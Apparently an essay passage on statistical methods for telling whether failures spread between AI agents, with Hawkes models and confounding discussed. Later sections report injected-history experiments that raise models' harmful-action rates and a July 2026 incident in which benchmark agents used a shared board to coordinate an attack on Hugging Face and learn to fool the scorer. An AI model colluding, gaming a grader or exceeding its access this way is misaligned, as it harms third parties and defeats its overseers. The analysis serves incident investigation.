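If failures hold steady at 100 an hour, the same monitor finds 100 an hour, 50 from the current hour and 50 from the one before. One hour, by chance, it finds 110. An analyst who works forward hour by hour subtracts the 50 left over from the previous hour and doubles the remaining 60, which gives an estimate of 120 failures. In the next hour, 60 of the 100 detections seem to be left over, so the analyst doubles the remaining 40 and gets 80. The estimates then alternate between 120 and 80 indefinitely, so ten extra detections in one hour add regular waves to the curve.

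These waves are consistent with the data. If failures alternated between 120 and 80, the monitor would find 60 + 40 = 100 every hour, just as it does when failures are steady.

The attenuation formula explains why this happens more generally. To restore a wave that has kept 29% of its height, back-projection has to multiply it by 3.4, and for a wave that has kept 0.7%, the factor is about 139. Chance variation in the detection counts is multiplied by the same factor, even though the delay never shrank it. The problem is worse for shorter waves because the delay shrinks them more, so they need a larger factor.

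Smoothing the estimate, or stopping after a few rounds, suppresses the false waves along with any real short ones. The number of peaks may then depend more on how much the analyst smooths than on the outbreak. One check is to simulate detections from a flat onset curve, with the same delays and number of cases, and back-project them. If the result has waves as tall as those in the original estimate, the original waves are not evidence of separate generations.

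Operators can avoid much of this by taking onset times from the logs and back-projecting them only for cases where none was recorded. *Projecting a second wave of COVID-19 in Japan with variable interventions* takes this approach with 6,540 confirmed cases in Tokyo and Osaka, keeping the recorded onset dates and estimating only the 1,126 that were missing.

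## What onset times alone can prove

Even a complete list of exact onset times may not show whether failures spread between agents. Some models of transmission and some models of a shared trigger assign the same probability to every possible list of onset times, so no statistical test based on these times can distinguish them. Other models predict different timing patterns, but an analyst can use those differences only by making assumptions about delays or about how the outside causes changed.

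### True and apparent contagion

The problem first came up in accident statistics. In 1920 Greenwood and Yule studied industrial accidents, assuming that each worker had a constant risk but that the risk differed between workers. Under that assumption, some workers have many accidents and others none, as if one accident made the next more likely. Feller points out in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications* that their formula is identical to one George Pólya derived by assuming real contagion. In Pólya's scheme, each ball drawn from an urn is put back along with more balls of the same colour, so drawing a white ball makes the next one more likely to be white.

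The same ambiguity applies to agents that share a tool with a fixed but unknown failure rate λ. Failures occur independently at that rate, which makes them a Poisson process. Suppose λ varies between deployments according to a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, so that its average is a ÷ b. The probability density of λ is then proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). The probability of seeing n failures at particular moments up to time t is proportional to λⁿ × e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives:

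λ^(a+n−1) × e^(−(b+t)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + t in place of b. Its average is the rate at which the analyst should now expect failures:

expected rate after n failures by time t = (a + n) ÷ (b + t)

In a Pólya process, the same formula gives the actual rate, and each failure raises it by 1 ÷ (b + t). If a is 2 and b is 2 hours, both processes start at one failure an hour. After four failures in the first hour, both continue at (2 + 4) ÷ (2 + 1) = 2 an hour. The four failures caused this increase if the process is contagious, but if the agents share a faulty tool, the rate was probably high all along and the failures are only evidence of it.

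The rate after every possible history determines the probability of every possible sequence of onsets. Since the two processes always have the same rate, they also give any sequence of n onsets in a period T the same probability density:

a × (a + 1) × … × (a + n − 1) × b^a ÷ (b + T)^(a+n)

This expression includes the number of onsets but not their individual times. An analyst could conclude no more from a log of a million onsets than from a log of ten.

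Feller gives football as another example. The number of goals per game follows a distribution that suggests contagion, either because one goal encourages the next or because some teams are better than others. He thinks a mixture of the two is usually closest to the truth, and says none of the distributions then in use could prove contagion.

The equivalence depends on an unusual kind of contagion, though. In a Pólya process, a failure raises the current rate by the same amount whether it happened a minute ago or an hour ago. Transmission through messages or files usually has a typical delay, so a model that includes the delay can use more of the information in the onset times.

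### The Hawkes process

The standard model of this kind is the Hawkes process, which adds a background rate to the renewal equation:

rate at time t = μ(t) + R × sum over earlier cases of g(t − onset of that case)

The background rate μ(t) covers failures with causes outside the agents. Each case temporarily raises the failure rate above this background, and the timing of the increase follows g, the distribution of generation intervals. Statisticians call the reproduction number, R, the branching ratio in this setting.

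Suppose the background is two failures an hour, R is 0.5, and the generation intervals are exponential with a mean of 15 minutes. A failure after a quiet period raises the rate from two an hour to four, and 15 minutes later the rate has fallen to about 2.7. On average, each background failure triggers half a failure directly, a quarter in the next generation, and so on, for a total of two counting itself. The overall rate is therefore four failures an hour, and earlier failures triggered half of them. More generally, R equals the share of failures triggered by other failures when the background is constant and R is below 1.

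Analysts usually fit the model by choosing the parameters that maximise the log-likelihood:

sum of log(rate at each onset) − total number of cases the model expects

A higher R raises the rate just after each case, which improves the first term if more cases follow closely. If they don't, the second term penalises the extra expected cases. Filimonov and Sornette (2013) warn in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that the search for the maximum can stop in the wrong place. In two months of data on stock-index futures, they found one solution with R = 0.08 and another with R = 1.11. The first fitted much better, but a search starting near the second would have stopped there and suggested explosive growth, which is possible whenever R is above 1.

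### When the background changes

Treating a changing background rate as constant is a more serious problem. Suppose independent failures occur at 2 an hour for the 12 hours of the night and at 20 an hour for the 12 hours of the day. The average over 24 hours is 11 an hour. But 240 of the 264 failures happen during the day, so just after a randomly chosen failure, the average rate is about 18 an hour. In a Hawkes model with a constant background rate, this excess can only come from failures causing further failures.

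Filimonov and Sornette tested how large the error can get. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud had used Hawkes models to argue that financial markets operate at R ≈ 1, where almost every price change is a reaction to earlier ones. Filimonov and Sornette, whose own estimates were 0.7 to 0.8, disputed this. They built artificial data that copied only the daily totals from the real market. Price changes within each day were independent, so the true R was zero. Fits to two-month stretches of these data gave an R close to 1 for almost the whole period from 1998 to 2012.

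Much smaller changes in background rate also raised the estimate of R. Joining two series that both had R = 0.5 gave an estimate of 0.9 when their background rates differed by 40%, and 1 when they differed by 60%.

The artificial data passed the usual check on the fit, even though the fitted model had the cause completely wrong. The check stretches and compresses time so that the model predicts one case per unit on average. If the model is right, the rescaled onsets should look like independent events at a constant rate.

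Correcting for a regular daily pattern helps only if the days are alike. On 18 September 2007, the US central bank cut its interest rate to 4.75% when investors had expected 5%, and trading jumped immediately. A correction based on the average day would wrongly attribute much of that jump to traders reacting to one another. Similarly, if an unannounced prompt change caused agents to fail in the middle of an ordinary working day, the correction would wrongly attribute many of those failures to spread between agents.

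*Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) reviews the later work on markets. Both sides of the original dispute had assumed a constant background rate. Results from models that let this rate vary over several months of data contradict the claim that markets operate at R = 1.

Imprecise timestamps can also create apparent transmission. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events at seven a second, grouped them into one-second packets, and then treated the times as accurate to a much finer scale. The fitted R was about 0.86, and it was about the same when the true value was 0.5, so the estimate reflected only the packets. An agent log that a server saves in ten-minute batches could have the same effect. Spreading each batch's onsets randomly over the full ten minutes avoids the false clusters, but it also erases any real pattern shorter than ten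 minutes.

### Estimating the background from the same onsets

If a constant background is the problem, one remedy is to estimate how the background changed. *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors in a chain of events* (Koyama and Shinomoto, 2020) estimates this from onset times alone by assuming that the background rate, μ(t), changes slowly. The method penalises sudden jumps in μ(t) and attributes short bursts to earlier events. It can detect a changing background, self-excitation, both or neither.

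They also worked out when it must fail. If outside influences vary slowly compared with the chain reaction, the method treats the background as constant whenever:

variance of the background × how long its swings last ÷ average background < 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − R))

For independent failures, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the background averages 10 failures an hour, with a standard deviation of 2 an hour and swings lasting about an hour, the left-hand side is 2² × 1 ÷ 10 = 0.4. This is below 0.5, so the method would miss the swings. At R = 0.5, the right-hand side doubles to 1 because chain reactions make the counts noisier.

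An analyst can make the opposite error by assuming no transmission and estimating only a changing background. If R is above about 0.29, that analysis can show fluctuations in the background even when the true background is constant. A model of either transmission or a changing background can therefore fit variation that the other caused.

What Koyama and Shinomoto's method detects depends most on how fast the background changes compared with how fast events trigger one another. When the two speeds are about equal, the method detects only self-excitation. When the background changes faster, it may detect only outside influence. Agent failures can fall into the second case, because a prompt update can reach a whole deployment within seconds while an agent takes minutes to read and act on a message.

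Koyama and Shinomoto tried the method on Reddit comments that mentioned the coronavirus in early 2020. They treated the first comments on a post as responses to the news and later ones as responses to other comments. The estimated background closely followed the rate of first comments in the two weeks they show, with R at 0.84 and 0.81. The agreement is encouraging, but the setting was favourable because news changed over hours and the typical reply took about half an hour. They acknowledge that nobody can strictly verify such a split without knowing where the events came from.

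### The dispute over mass shootings

Researchers have used these models for more than a decade to ask whether mass shootings in the United States encourage further ones. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano et al., 2015) estimated that each mass killing with firearms leads to at least 0.30 new ones, and that the increased risk lasts 13 days on average. The result was statistically strong (p = 0.0015). According to *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026), two groups that reanalysed the same data found no contagion.

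In response, *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* (Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez, 2018) attributed the conflicting results to binning, or counting events per day, week or month instead of using their exact times. Binning can hide a short chain reaction. For example, failures at 10:05, 10:10, 11:05 and 11:10 come in pairs five minutes apart, while failures at 10:05, 10:35, 11:05 and 11:35 are evenly spaced, but both sets give two failures per hourly bar. A likelihood based on exact times can tell them apart, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the background.

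In *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, Boyd and Molyneux (2022) fitted a more flexible model to four data sets that define a mass shooting differently. The model did not assume how quickly contagion fades.

| Data set | Incidents | New incidents caused by each | Of these, within 13 days | Share from background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 10% |
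| Stanford, 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 28% |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2019 | 2,024 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 35% |
| Mother Jones, 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 0.004 | 55% |

If the estimates are taken at face value, other shootings caused between 45% and 90% of the incidents. But the model assumes a constant background rate, which Boyd and Molyneux acknowledge may be too simple. In the Mother Jones data, 40% of the incidents fall in the last five of about 21 years. Filimonov and Sornette's experiments show that such a rise in the rate can produce a high R without contagion.

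The delays also cast doubt on short-term contagion. In the Brady data, 79% of the supposed follow-on incidents come more than 13 days after the incident that supposedly caused them, and in the Mother Jones data almost all do. A slow rise and fall in the background rate would produce the same long-delayed clustering. The Gun Violence Archive data fit short-term contagion better, because about 94% of the effect falls within 13 days, although the counts also trend upwards.

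Diouane and Silver split 200 public mass shootings by whether the perpetrator died at the scene. Their largest estimate is that each incident with a surviving perpetrator triggers, on average, 0.34 incidents in which the perpetrator dies, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.81. They too assume a constant background rate. Their method restricts every effect to values between 0 and 1, so no interval can extend below zero. An interval that starts slightly above zero is therefore weak evidence of contagion.

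Studies of whether severe violence spreads disagree partly about what counts as spread. *When severe violence becomes a script* argues that some studies test whether the overall rate rises after an incident, while others examine whether a particular offender copied an earlier one. Diouane and Silver cite research on known copycats in which nearly 80% attacked more than a year after their role model, with an average gap of about eight years. A search for two-week clusters would miss most of these cases. It would be just as hard to tell from onset times that an agent had picked up a harmful workaround from a months-old file.

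### Three explanations for two clusters

A small example shows how much a likelihood comparison can settle. Ten agents fail between 10:00 and noon on Monday, and another ten fail between 10:00 and noon on Tuesday. None fail in between. There are three possible explanations:

- **One trigger.** A single event, such as a faulty prompt that an operator soon withdrew, exposed all the agents before Monday's failures.
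- **Transmission.** The agents that failed on Monday left messages that others read and acted on a day later.
- **A persistent trigger with daily batches.** A tool stayed broken, and the operator started a new batch of agents each morning.

All three can account for Monday's ten cases, so the comparison depends on what each predicts for the next 24 hours, which the curve divides into twelve two-hour bars. The first eleven bars are empty and the last contains ten cases.

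The delay distribution for a new failure is usually unknown, so the fairest test of the first explanation allows any distribution with a single peak. It can peak on Monday morning and then level off, but it can't fall to zero overnight and rise again. To make ten cases on Tuesday as likely as possible, it has to spread ten expected cases evenly over all twelve bars, which puts 0.83 in each. If the counts follow Poisson distributions, the probability of eleven empty bars and then ten cases is:

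e^(−10) × (10/12)^10 ÷ 10! = 2 × 10⁻¹²

The second explanation fits best if R = 1 and the generation interval is about 24 hours, so that Monday's ten cases are expected to cause ten more on Tuesday. The third fits best if the broken tool is expected to cause ten failures in each batch. Under either explanation, the probability of no cases overnight and ten on Tuesday is e^(−10) × 10^10 ÷ 10!, or 0.125.

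| Explanation | Expected cases, Monday noon to Tuesday 10:00 | Expected cases, Tuesday 10:00 to noon | Probability of what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 9.2 | 0.83 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Transmission | 0 | 10 | 0.125 |
| Persistent trigger, daily batches | 0 | 10 | 0.125 |

The data favour each of the last two explanations over the first by a factor of 12^10, or about 62 billion. No reasonable penalty for their extra flexibility would reverse that preference. The analyst can therefore reject a single trigger with a single-peaked delay. A single trigger with two kinds of delay is still possible, for instance if half the agents reached the faulty step immediately and the other half a day later.

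The likelihood ratio between transmission and daily batches is exactly 1, so an analyst who thought batches twice as likely before seeing the log should still think so afterwards. Further waves don't help distinguish the two as long as both explanations can be adjusted to fit them. If 20 agents fail on Wednesday and 40 on Thursday, R may have risen to 2, or the operator may have doubled the batch size.

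More precise onset times help only a little. Transmission usually makes each successive wave wider, unless the agents all wake at fixed times. But with ten roughly normally distributed onset times in each cluster, one cluster's standard deviation would have to be about twice the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

### Assumptions that can separate the explanations

Knowing the delay distribution would help most in this example. Suppose tests on other copies of the agent show that a harmful message always takes effect within three hours. With R = 1, Monday's cases should then have caused about ten more by 15:00 the same day. The chance of seeing none is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so direct transmission becomes very unlikely. But the tests have to match the real deployment. If the agents can't read messages overnight, or if a file stays in use for days, the three-hour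 limit from the tests doesn't apply.

The delays also have to come from a source outside the outbreak. An analyst who assumes transmission will infer a 24-hour generation interval from the two clusters, so using that interval as evidence of transmission would be circular.

A measured background can also test the batch explanation. Suppose the operator's records show that 100 agents started on Monday and 300 on Tuesday. If the broken tool makes a tenth of them fail, we would expect 30 failures on Tuesday, but only ten occurred. The chance of ten or fewer is about 2 in 100,000, which counts heavily against the batch explanation unless something else made Tuesday's agents less likely to fail. Without such records, the analyst has to assume a smooth background, which is reasonable for a gradual rise in workload but not for updates and batch launches.

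Daily clusters that continue for weeks provide a further test, if batches stay equal under the batch explanation and R stays at 1 under transmission. If only five agents fail one day, the batch explanation still predicts ten failures the next day, while transmission predicts five. Transmission also lets the counts drift over time. Starting from ten cases, the count nine days later has a standard deviation of about 9.5 under transmission, compared with 3.2 under equal batches. But a hidden cause that lasts several days, such as a tool that works worse in some weeks, would also make low counts follow low counts, even without transmission.

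An operator can distinguish even the Pólya process from its Poisson twin by restarting the same agents with empty memories and the same tool. In the example with a = 2 and b = 2 hours, four agents failed in the first hour. If the tool has a constant failure rate, the operator should expect two failures in the first hour after the restart, because the four earlier failures suggest a high rate. If the failures were contagious, the restart removes their influence and the expected number is one. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) notes the property behind this test, which is that one long observation is not equivalent to many short ones when the rate is uncertain, because earlier events give information about later ones.

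A single restart proves little because one or two failures are common under both explanations, so the operator would have to repeat the comparison many times with the same tool. If each run used a different tool with its own unknown failure rate, both explanations would predict one failure in the first hour, and no number of runs could distinguish them.

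## Adding each agent's exposure history to the onset times

Besides onset times, agent logs can record when each agent started, which prompt and software it ran, and what it read before it failed. An analyst can use these records to compare each agent that failed with agents that were running at the same moment but did not fail.

### The same onsets on four clocks

An epidemic curve shows onsets in calendar time. An analyst can also plot them by the time since each agent started, since its last configuration change (such as a new prompt or model version), or since it last read another agent's output. Onsets should cluster most tightly when the analyst measures time from the event that exposed each agent to the cause.

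| Cause | Clock on which onsets cluster |
|---|---|
| A service outage that hits all running agents at once | Calendar time |
| A difficult step or time limit at a fixed point in each run | Time since the agent started |
| A faulty prompt that an operator releases in stages | Time since the last configuration change |
| A harmful message that agents read at different times | Time since the last read |

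In an invented example, four agents fail one morning:

| Agent | Started | Loaded new prompt | Last read a shared board | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 08:00 | 09:10 | 09:45 | 09:50 |
| B | 09:00 | 09:30 | 09:35 | 10:11 |
| C | 07:30 | 10:00 | 10:20 | 10:38 |
| D | 10:15 | 10:30 | 10:35 | 11:12 |

The failures are spread over 82 minutes, and the agents had been running for between 57 minutes and more than three hours when they failed. The time since the last read varies from 5 to 37 minutes. But every agent failed 38 to 42 minutes after loading the new prompt, so the operator should check the prompt first. If the agents had loaded the prompt only at launch, the time since launch and the time since loading the prompt would have been the same, and the operator could not have told a faulty prompt from a difficult step 40 minutes into the task.

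The reading clock is the easiest to misread. If agents check a board every ten minutes, every failure comes within ten minutes of a read, whatever caused it. Frequent checks can also hide a real effect, because each check resets the clock. An agent that reads a harmful message at 09:00 may have checked the board a dozen more times before acting on it at 11:00. It is safer to start the clock when an agent first reads something written by an agent that is already a case.

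Even if failures cluster tightly on that clock, the board may not have caused them, because an agent that runs into trouble may look for help there shortly before it fails.

### Failures per agent at risk

The clocks use only the agents that failed. To find out whether readers failed more often than other agents, the analyst needs the rate of onset, which is the number of new cases divided by the total time agents spent at risk. An agent that starts at 10:15 and fails at 10:45 contributes half an agent-hour. Thirty cases in 600 agent-hours give a rate of 0.05 per agent-hour.

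An agent's time before it first reads the board should be counted as non-reader time. Suppose that 200 agents start at 09:00, that a fifth of those still running fail each hour, and that the board has no effect. By 10:00, 40 have failed. Half of the remaining 160 then read the board, and in the next hour 16 readers and 16 non-readers fail. An analyst who sorts agents by whether they ever read the board finds that 16 of 80 readers failed (20%), compared with 56 of 120 non-readers (47%). The 40 agents that failed before anyone read the board are all counted as non-readers, which makes the board look protective. Between 10:00 and 11:00, the failure rate was 20% in both groups.

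### A model with a shared rate and recent contact

A simple hazard model, which describes each agent's rate of failure from moment to moment, combines these records:

rate for agent i at time t = a(t) × (1 + s × cᵢ(t))

The shared term a(t) is the failure rate of an agent with no recent contact, and it can change in any way over time. The contact term cᵢ(t) counts the cases whose output agent i has read recently, for instance in the last half hour. Each of those cases adds s times a(t) to the agent's failure rate, so contact has no effect if s is zero. If a(t) is 0.02 an hour and s is 4, an agent that has just read posts from two cases fails at a rate of 0.02 × (1 + 8) = 0.18 an hour.

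The shared term cancels out when the analyst asks only which agent failed next:

probability that agent i is next = (1 + s × cᵢ) ÷ sum of (1 + s × cⱼ) over all agents at risk

If 10 of 100 agents at risk have each read one case's output, and contact has no effect, those 10 should account for about 10% of the next failures. If they account for half, their combined weight, 10 × (1 + s), must equal the other agents' combined weight of 90, so s is 8. A faulty update that doubled every agent's failure rate would leave these shares unchanged. The changing background that biases a Hawkes model therefore doesn't bias this estimate, as long as it affects all agents equally.

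The reading records can also help distinguish transmission from daily batches in the example with ten failures on Monday and ten on Tuesday. Suppose 100 agents ran on Tuesday, 20 of them had read Monday's messages, and all ten failures were among those 20. If reading made no difference and all 100 agents were equally likely to fail, the chance of this would be about 1 in 94 million.

Biologists use a very similar model, network-based diffusion analysis, to study how behaviour spreads among animals. *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* explains that the model estimates social and individual learning from the order in which animals pick up a behaviour or the times when they do. *Social Network Analysis Shows Direct Evidence for Social Transmission of Tool Use* applied the order-based version to 30 wild chimpanzees and included their age, sex and time in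 the community as possible confounders.

Using exact times adds information, but the results can again depend on the assumed baseline rate. In *The influence of task difficulty, social tolerance and model success*, a study of Barbary macaques, some time-based models supported social learning under some assumed baseline rates but not others. The researchers drew their conclusions from the order alone. *Social information use increases with decreasing winter temperature in a passerine bird* did the same after its estimates of social transmission varied widely with the baseline.

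Other animal studies suggest ways to define contact. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* compared two measures, the number of times a chimpanzee had watched others solve a task and the number of different individuals it had watched. For agents, the choice between these measures determines whether ten posts from one case count as ten contacts or one. *Network-based diffusion analysis reveals context-specific dominance of dance communication in foraging honeybees* included several kinds of social connection in one model. An operator could do the same to estimate separate effects for messages, files and saved memories.

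The order in which agents fail provides no evidence about transmission if every agent has had the same contact. For example, when 400 agents read one post in the same minute, the contact term is equal for all of them and cancels out along with the background term.

### A thirtyfold difference that disappears

The model also assumes that agents differ only in their contact. Suppose 200 of 1,000 agents read a shared board before 10:00. In the next hour, 60 of the readers (30%) and 8 of the 800 non-readers (1%) fail. This 30-fold difference looks like strong evidence that the board spreads the failure.

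The analyst then checks which agents had a task that was impossible to complete by permitted means:

| Task | Readers that failed | Non-readers that failed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 60 of 180 (33%) | 8 of 24 (33%) | 1 |
| Possible | 0 of 20 | 0 of 776 | – |
| All | 60 of 200 (30%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 30 |

An agent with an impossible task had a one-in-three chance of failing whether or not it read the board. Readers failed 30 times as often as non-readers because 90% of them had impossible tasks, compared with 3% of non-readers. Agents probably went to the board for help when they got stuck. The failures would still have happened if the board had been closed, but not if the impossible tasks had been withdrawn.

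The ratio of 1 is uncertain because it depends on only eight failures among 24 non-readers. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.8, so reading the board could have raised the failure rate by up to 80%.

Splitting the agents this way can also hide a real effect. Suppose a message on the board told agents to delete a file that their task required. Agents that followed it would make their own tasks impossible, and comparing only agents with impossible tasks would miss that harm. The operator should classify each task as it stood before the agent read the board.

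### Troubled agents and similar agents

The board example is one case of a general problem. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates it with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, because both are thrill-seekers (which may be why they are friends), or because both are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian from jumping only if there was some form of contagion.

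Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to form ties. Shalizi and Thomas show why it looks like contagion when nobody has recorded the trait those individuals share. In their example, Ian jumps after his friend Joey does. Joey's jump is evidence that Joey is a thrill-seeker, and since thrill-seekers tend to befriend each other, it is also evidence that Ian is one. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's even if Joey had no influence on him. The link remains after accounting for Ian's past behaviour, even if all the relationships between the variables are assumed to be linear. To separate homophily from contagion, the analyst has to observe either the traits that drive the behaviour or the traits that drive the ties. For agents, that means recording what makes them fail or what makes them open the board.

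*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily from environmental confounding, in which connected people share surroundings that affect them both. Agents on one team may share a folder and also depend on the same broken tool. Their failures then line up with which agents share files, even if the files are harmless.

Conversely, spread between agents can be mistaken for a shared cause. Shalizi and Thomas simulated two groups whose members mostly had ties within their own group. Each member started with a random choice between two options and then repeatedly copied a neighbour. Group membership came to predict members' choices, although it did not influence them, and the direction of the association reversed during a single run. Similarly, if agents with the same model version mostly read one another's files, a failure that happens to start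 among them may look like a fault in that version.

Shalizi and Thomas also describe a check, from work by Elwert and Christakis, that measures the apparent influence of someone who could not have had any. An operator could compare agents that read the harmful post with agents that opened a harmless post on the same board at about the same time. If both groups fail equally often, the content of the harmful post probably isn't the cause. The check works only if agents already having the same amount of trouble are equally likely to open either post.

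Some evidence suggests that similar agents gather in the same places. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, studied language in 42 Moltbook forums. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and significantly less alike in 8. Long-standing members did not converge, but newcomers' first posts already resembled the forum they joined, and agents whose posts fitted in stayed active longer. An analyst who saw only the forum averages could have mistaken this sorting for imitation.

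*MoltNet* (2026) calls conflict on Moltbook contagious because replies contained more conflict after early hostile posts. But a contentious topic could produce both the hostile posts and the later conflict. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) warns that links between replies show association rather than causal intent.

### RogueHandoff-20

An operator can avoid the problem by showing the board to a randomly chosen half of the agents, so that neither trouble nor similarity affects which agents read it. Researchers can also give agents the harmful material directly. Tencent's Zhuque Lab did this in September 2026 with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated workplace tasks described in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*.

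The researchers gave a malicious request to a version of the Qwen-27B model with weakened refusals. The model inspected the task with two harmless tool calls and then issued a harmful one. The researchers froze the history before that call took effect, presented it to another model as that model's own earlier work, and told it to continue. They also gave each model a legitimate version of the task and, separately, the malicious request without the history. They used a protected log to count only the prohibited changes that the tested model itself carried out.

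| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after direct request | Harm after injected history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The rise from 0–5% to 40–95% overstates the influence of another agent's work, because the injected history includes the malicious request. The direct request is a fairer baseline, and the history added between 5 and 45 percentage points to it. Qwen already obeyed 90% of the direct requests. For DeepSeek, the history changed nine outcomes from harmless to harmful and none from harmful to harmless.

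The amount of history a model received also mattered. When the researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash shortened histories, it caused harm in 6 of the 22 runs where the history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where it broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. DeepSeek caused no harm in its 60 runs with shortened histories, but it didn't complete any of those tasks safely either. Of those runs, 22 timed out and the rest ended unresolved.

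These results show that some models readily continue harmful work, but not that failures spread naturally between agents. The researchers chose what each model received, and a model may be influenced more by its own apparent history than by a stranger's post. They also ran each scenario only once per condition, and a model that did no harm in 20 normal tasks could still have a true harm rate of up to 13.9%.

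The experiment also stopped after one handoff, so it can't provide a reproduction number (R). If 40% of recipients adopt a harmful plan, R is 1.2 when each case reaches three agents and 0.4 when each reaches only one. The Tencent researchers say that a study of natural spread would have to track which session read which fragment and what that session did next.

### What the logs must hold

To make the comparisons above, an analyst needs the following records for every agent:

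| Record | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| A time for every action, including failed attempts | To date the onset and see whether trouble began before a read |
| Synchronised clocks | To put events from different machines in order |
| Reads as well as writes | To know what reached each agent, and when |
| Start and stop times | To count the agents at risk |
| Configuration versions and the time each agent loaded them | To detect faulty updates and staged releases |

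Small clock errors can reverse the recorded order of exposure and failure. If a board's clock runs three minutes slow, it logs a read at 10:06 as 10:03. An agent that failed at 10:05, before reading the harmful post, then seems to have read it first. Message identifiers help establish part of the order even when the clocks are wrong, because an agent can't read a message before someone has written it.

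Reads are harder to record completely because agents may have unintended channels. In a separate test, the Tencent researchers started two supposedly isolated containers with the default Docker settings of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents. One container could read text from the other over a shared network. A log of board reads would miss this channel and wrongly list some agents as unexposed, which usually makes the effect of contact look smaller than it is.

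*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep complete inputs and outputs for an agent's model and other components, with timestamps and session identifiers. Complete inputs show what entered the agent's context, which may be only part of a file it opened. The paper also calls for the exact model and system version, a log of changes, and the state of each tool before, during and after use.

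Standards for such logs are still at an early stage. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for event logging in AI systems, had reached its final draft by June 2026. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as under publication. The German engineering association VDE describes a European counterpart, EN 18229-1, which includes requirements for monitoring systems after their release.

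Some proposals deal specifically with agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires each record to identify the agent, its action and the outcome, and links the records so that later tampering is detectable. The links protect existing entries but can't reveal a read that nobody logged. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) also covers messages, tool calls and reasoning. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (IETF, 2026) is intended to make data access traceable and to link agents that delegate work to one another. All three are drafts, not adopted standards.

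OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, has a more practical format for developers. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.40 of OpenTelemetry's conventions added a record for retrieval, which could capture many reads. The conventions for AI systems were still in development in May 2026.

Operators also have to keep the logs long enough that they still exist when a failure is detected. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation, and they recommend a similar approach. OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to detect the Medicare breach, and logs deleted after 30 days would have been gone by then.

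Extending storage only for violations creates another problem, because the logs of the agents that did not fail are still deleted, and an analyst needs them for comparison. In the board example, the analyst would find that 88% of the 68 agents that failed had read the board, but couldn't tell whether that share was higher than among the other 932 of the 1,000 agents.

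## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident read as an outbreak

Besides onset times, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI that show what each agent read, wrote and did. But most of the transcripts came from a search for traces of the message board, so agents that never found the board are largely missing and there is no good comparison group.

### From impossible tasks to a shared board

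The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way, so many agents had tasks they couldn't complete by permitted means. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in several batches, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. The earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July.

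OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents installed software from the same internal store, a program called Artifactory, where they could leave text for others to find. Some were doing so by 17:00 on 8 July. At about 23:00 another agent, which had concluded that its task was impossible, started the main board by posting a request for help in a different part of the store.

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used that board and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

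### Two onsets

Joining the board and joining the attack need separate case definitions, because an agent could use the board for days before it took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues also separate reading the board from writing to it. Their early counts include only agents that had posted, so they leave out any agent that had only read the board.

The AI classifier behind the figure of 700 used a broad definition of joining the attack, which included steps that clearly served it, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. An agent asked the board for such credentials on the morning of 9 July, nearly two days before any agent got data out of Hugging Face's servers. Counting only unauthorised access to those servers would give some agents a later onset and probably produce fewer than 700 cases.

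The published figures allow a rough version of both curves:

| Time (UTC) | Joining the board | Joining the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | First message | – |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted | – |
| 9 July, about 05:00 | 76 agents have posted | – |
| 10 July | Many more join as new agents start | An agent finds working credentials |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | More new agents start during the day | About 20% of agents on the board |
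| 11 July, 08:00–09:00 | – | Peak hour for joining |
| 11 July, afternoon | – | Over 90% of agents on the board |
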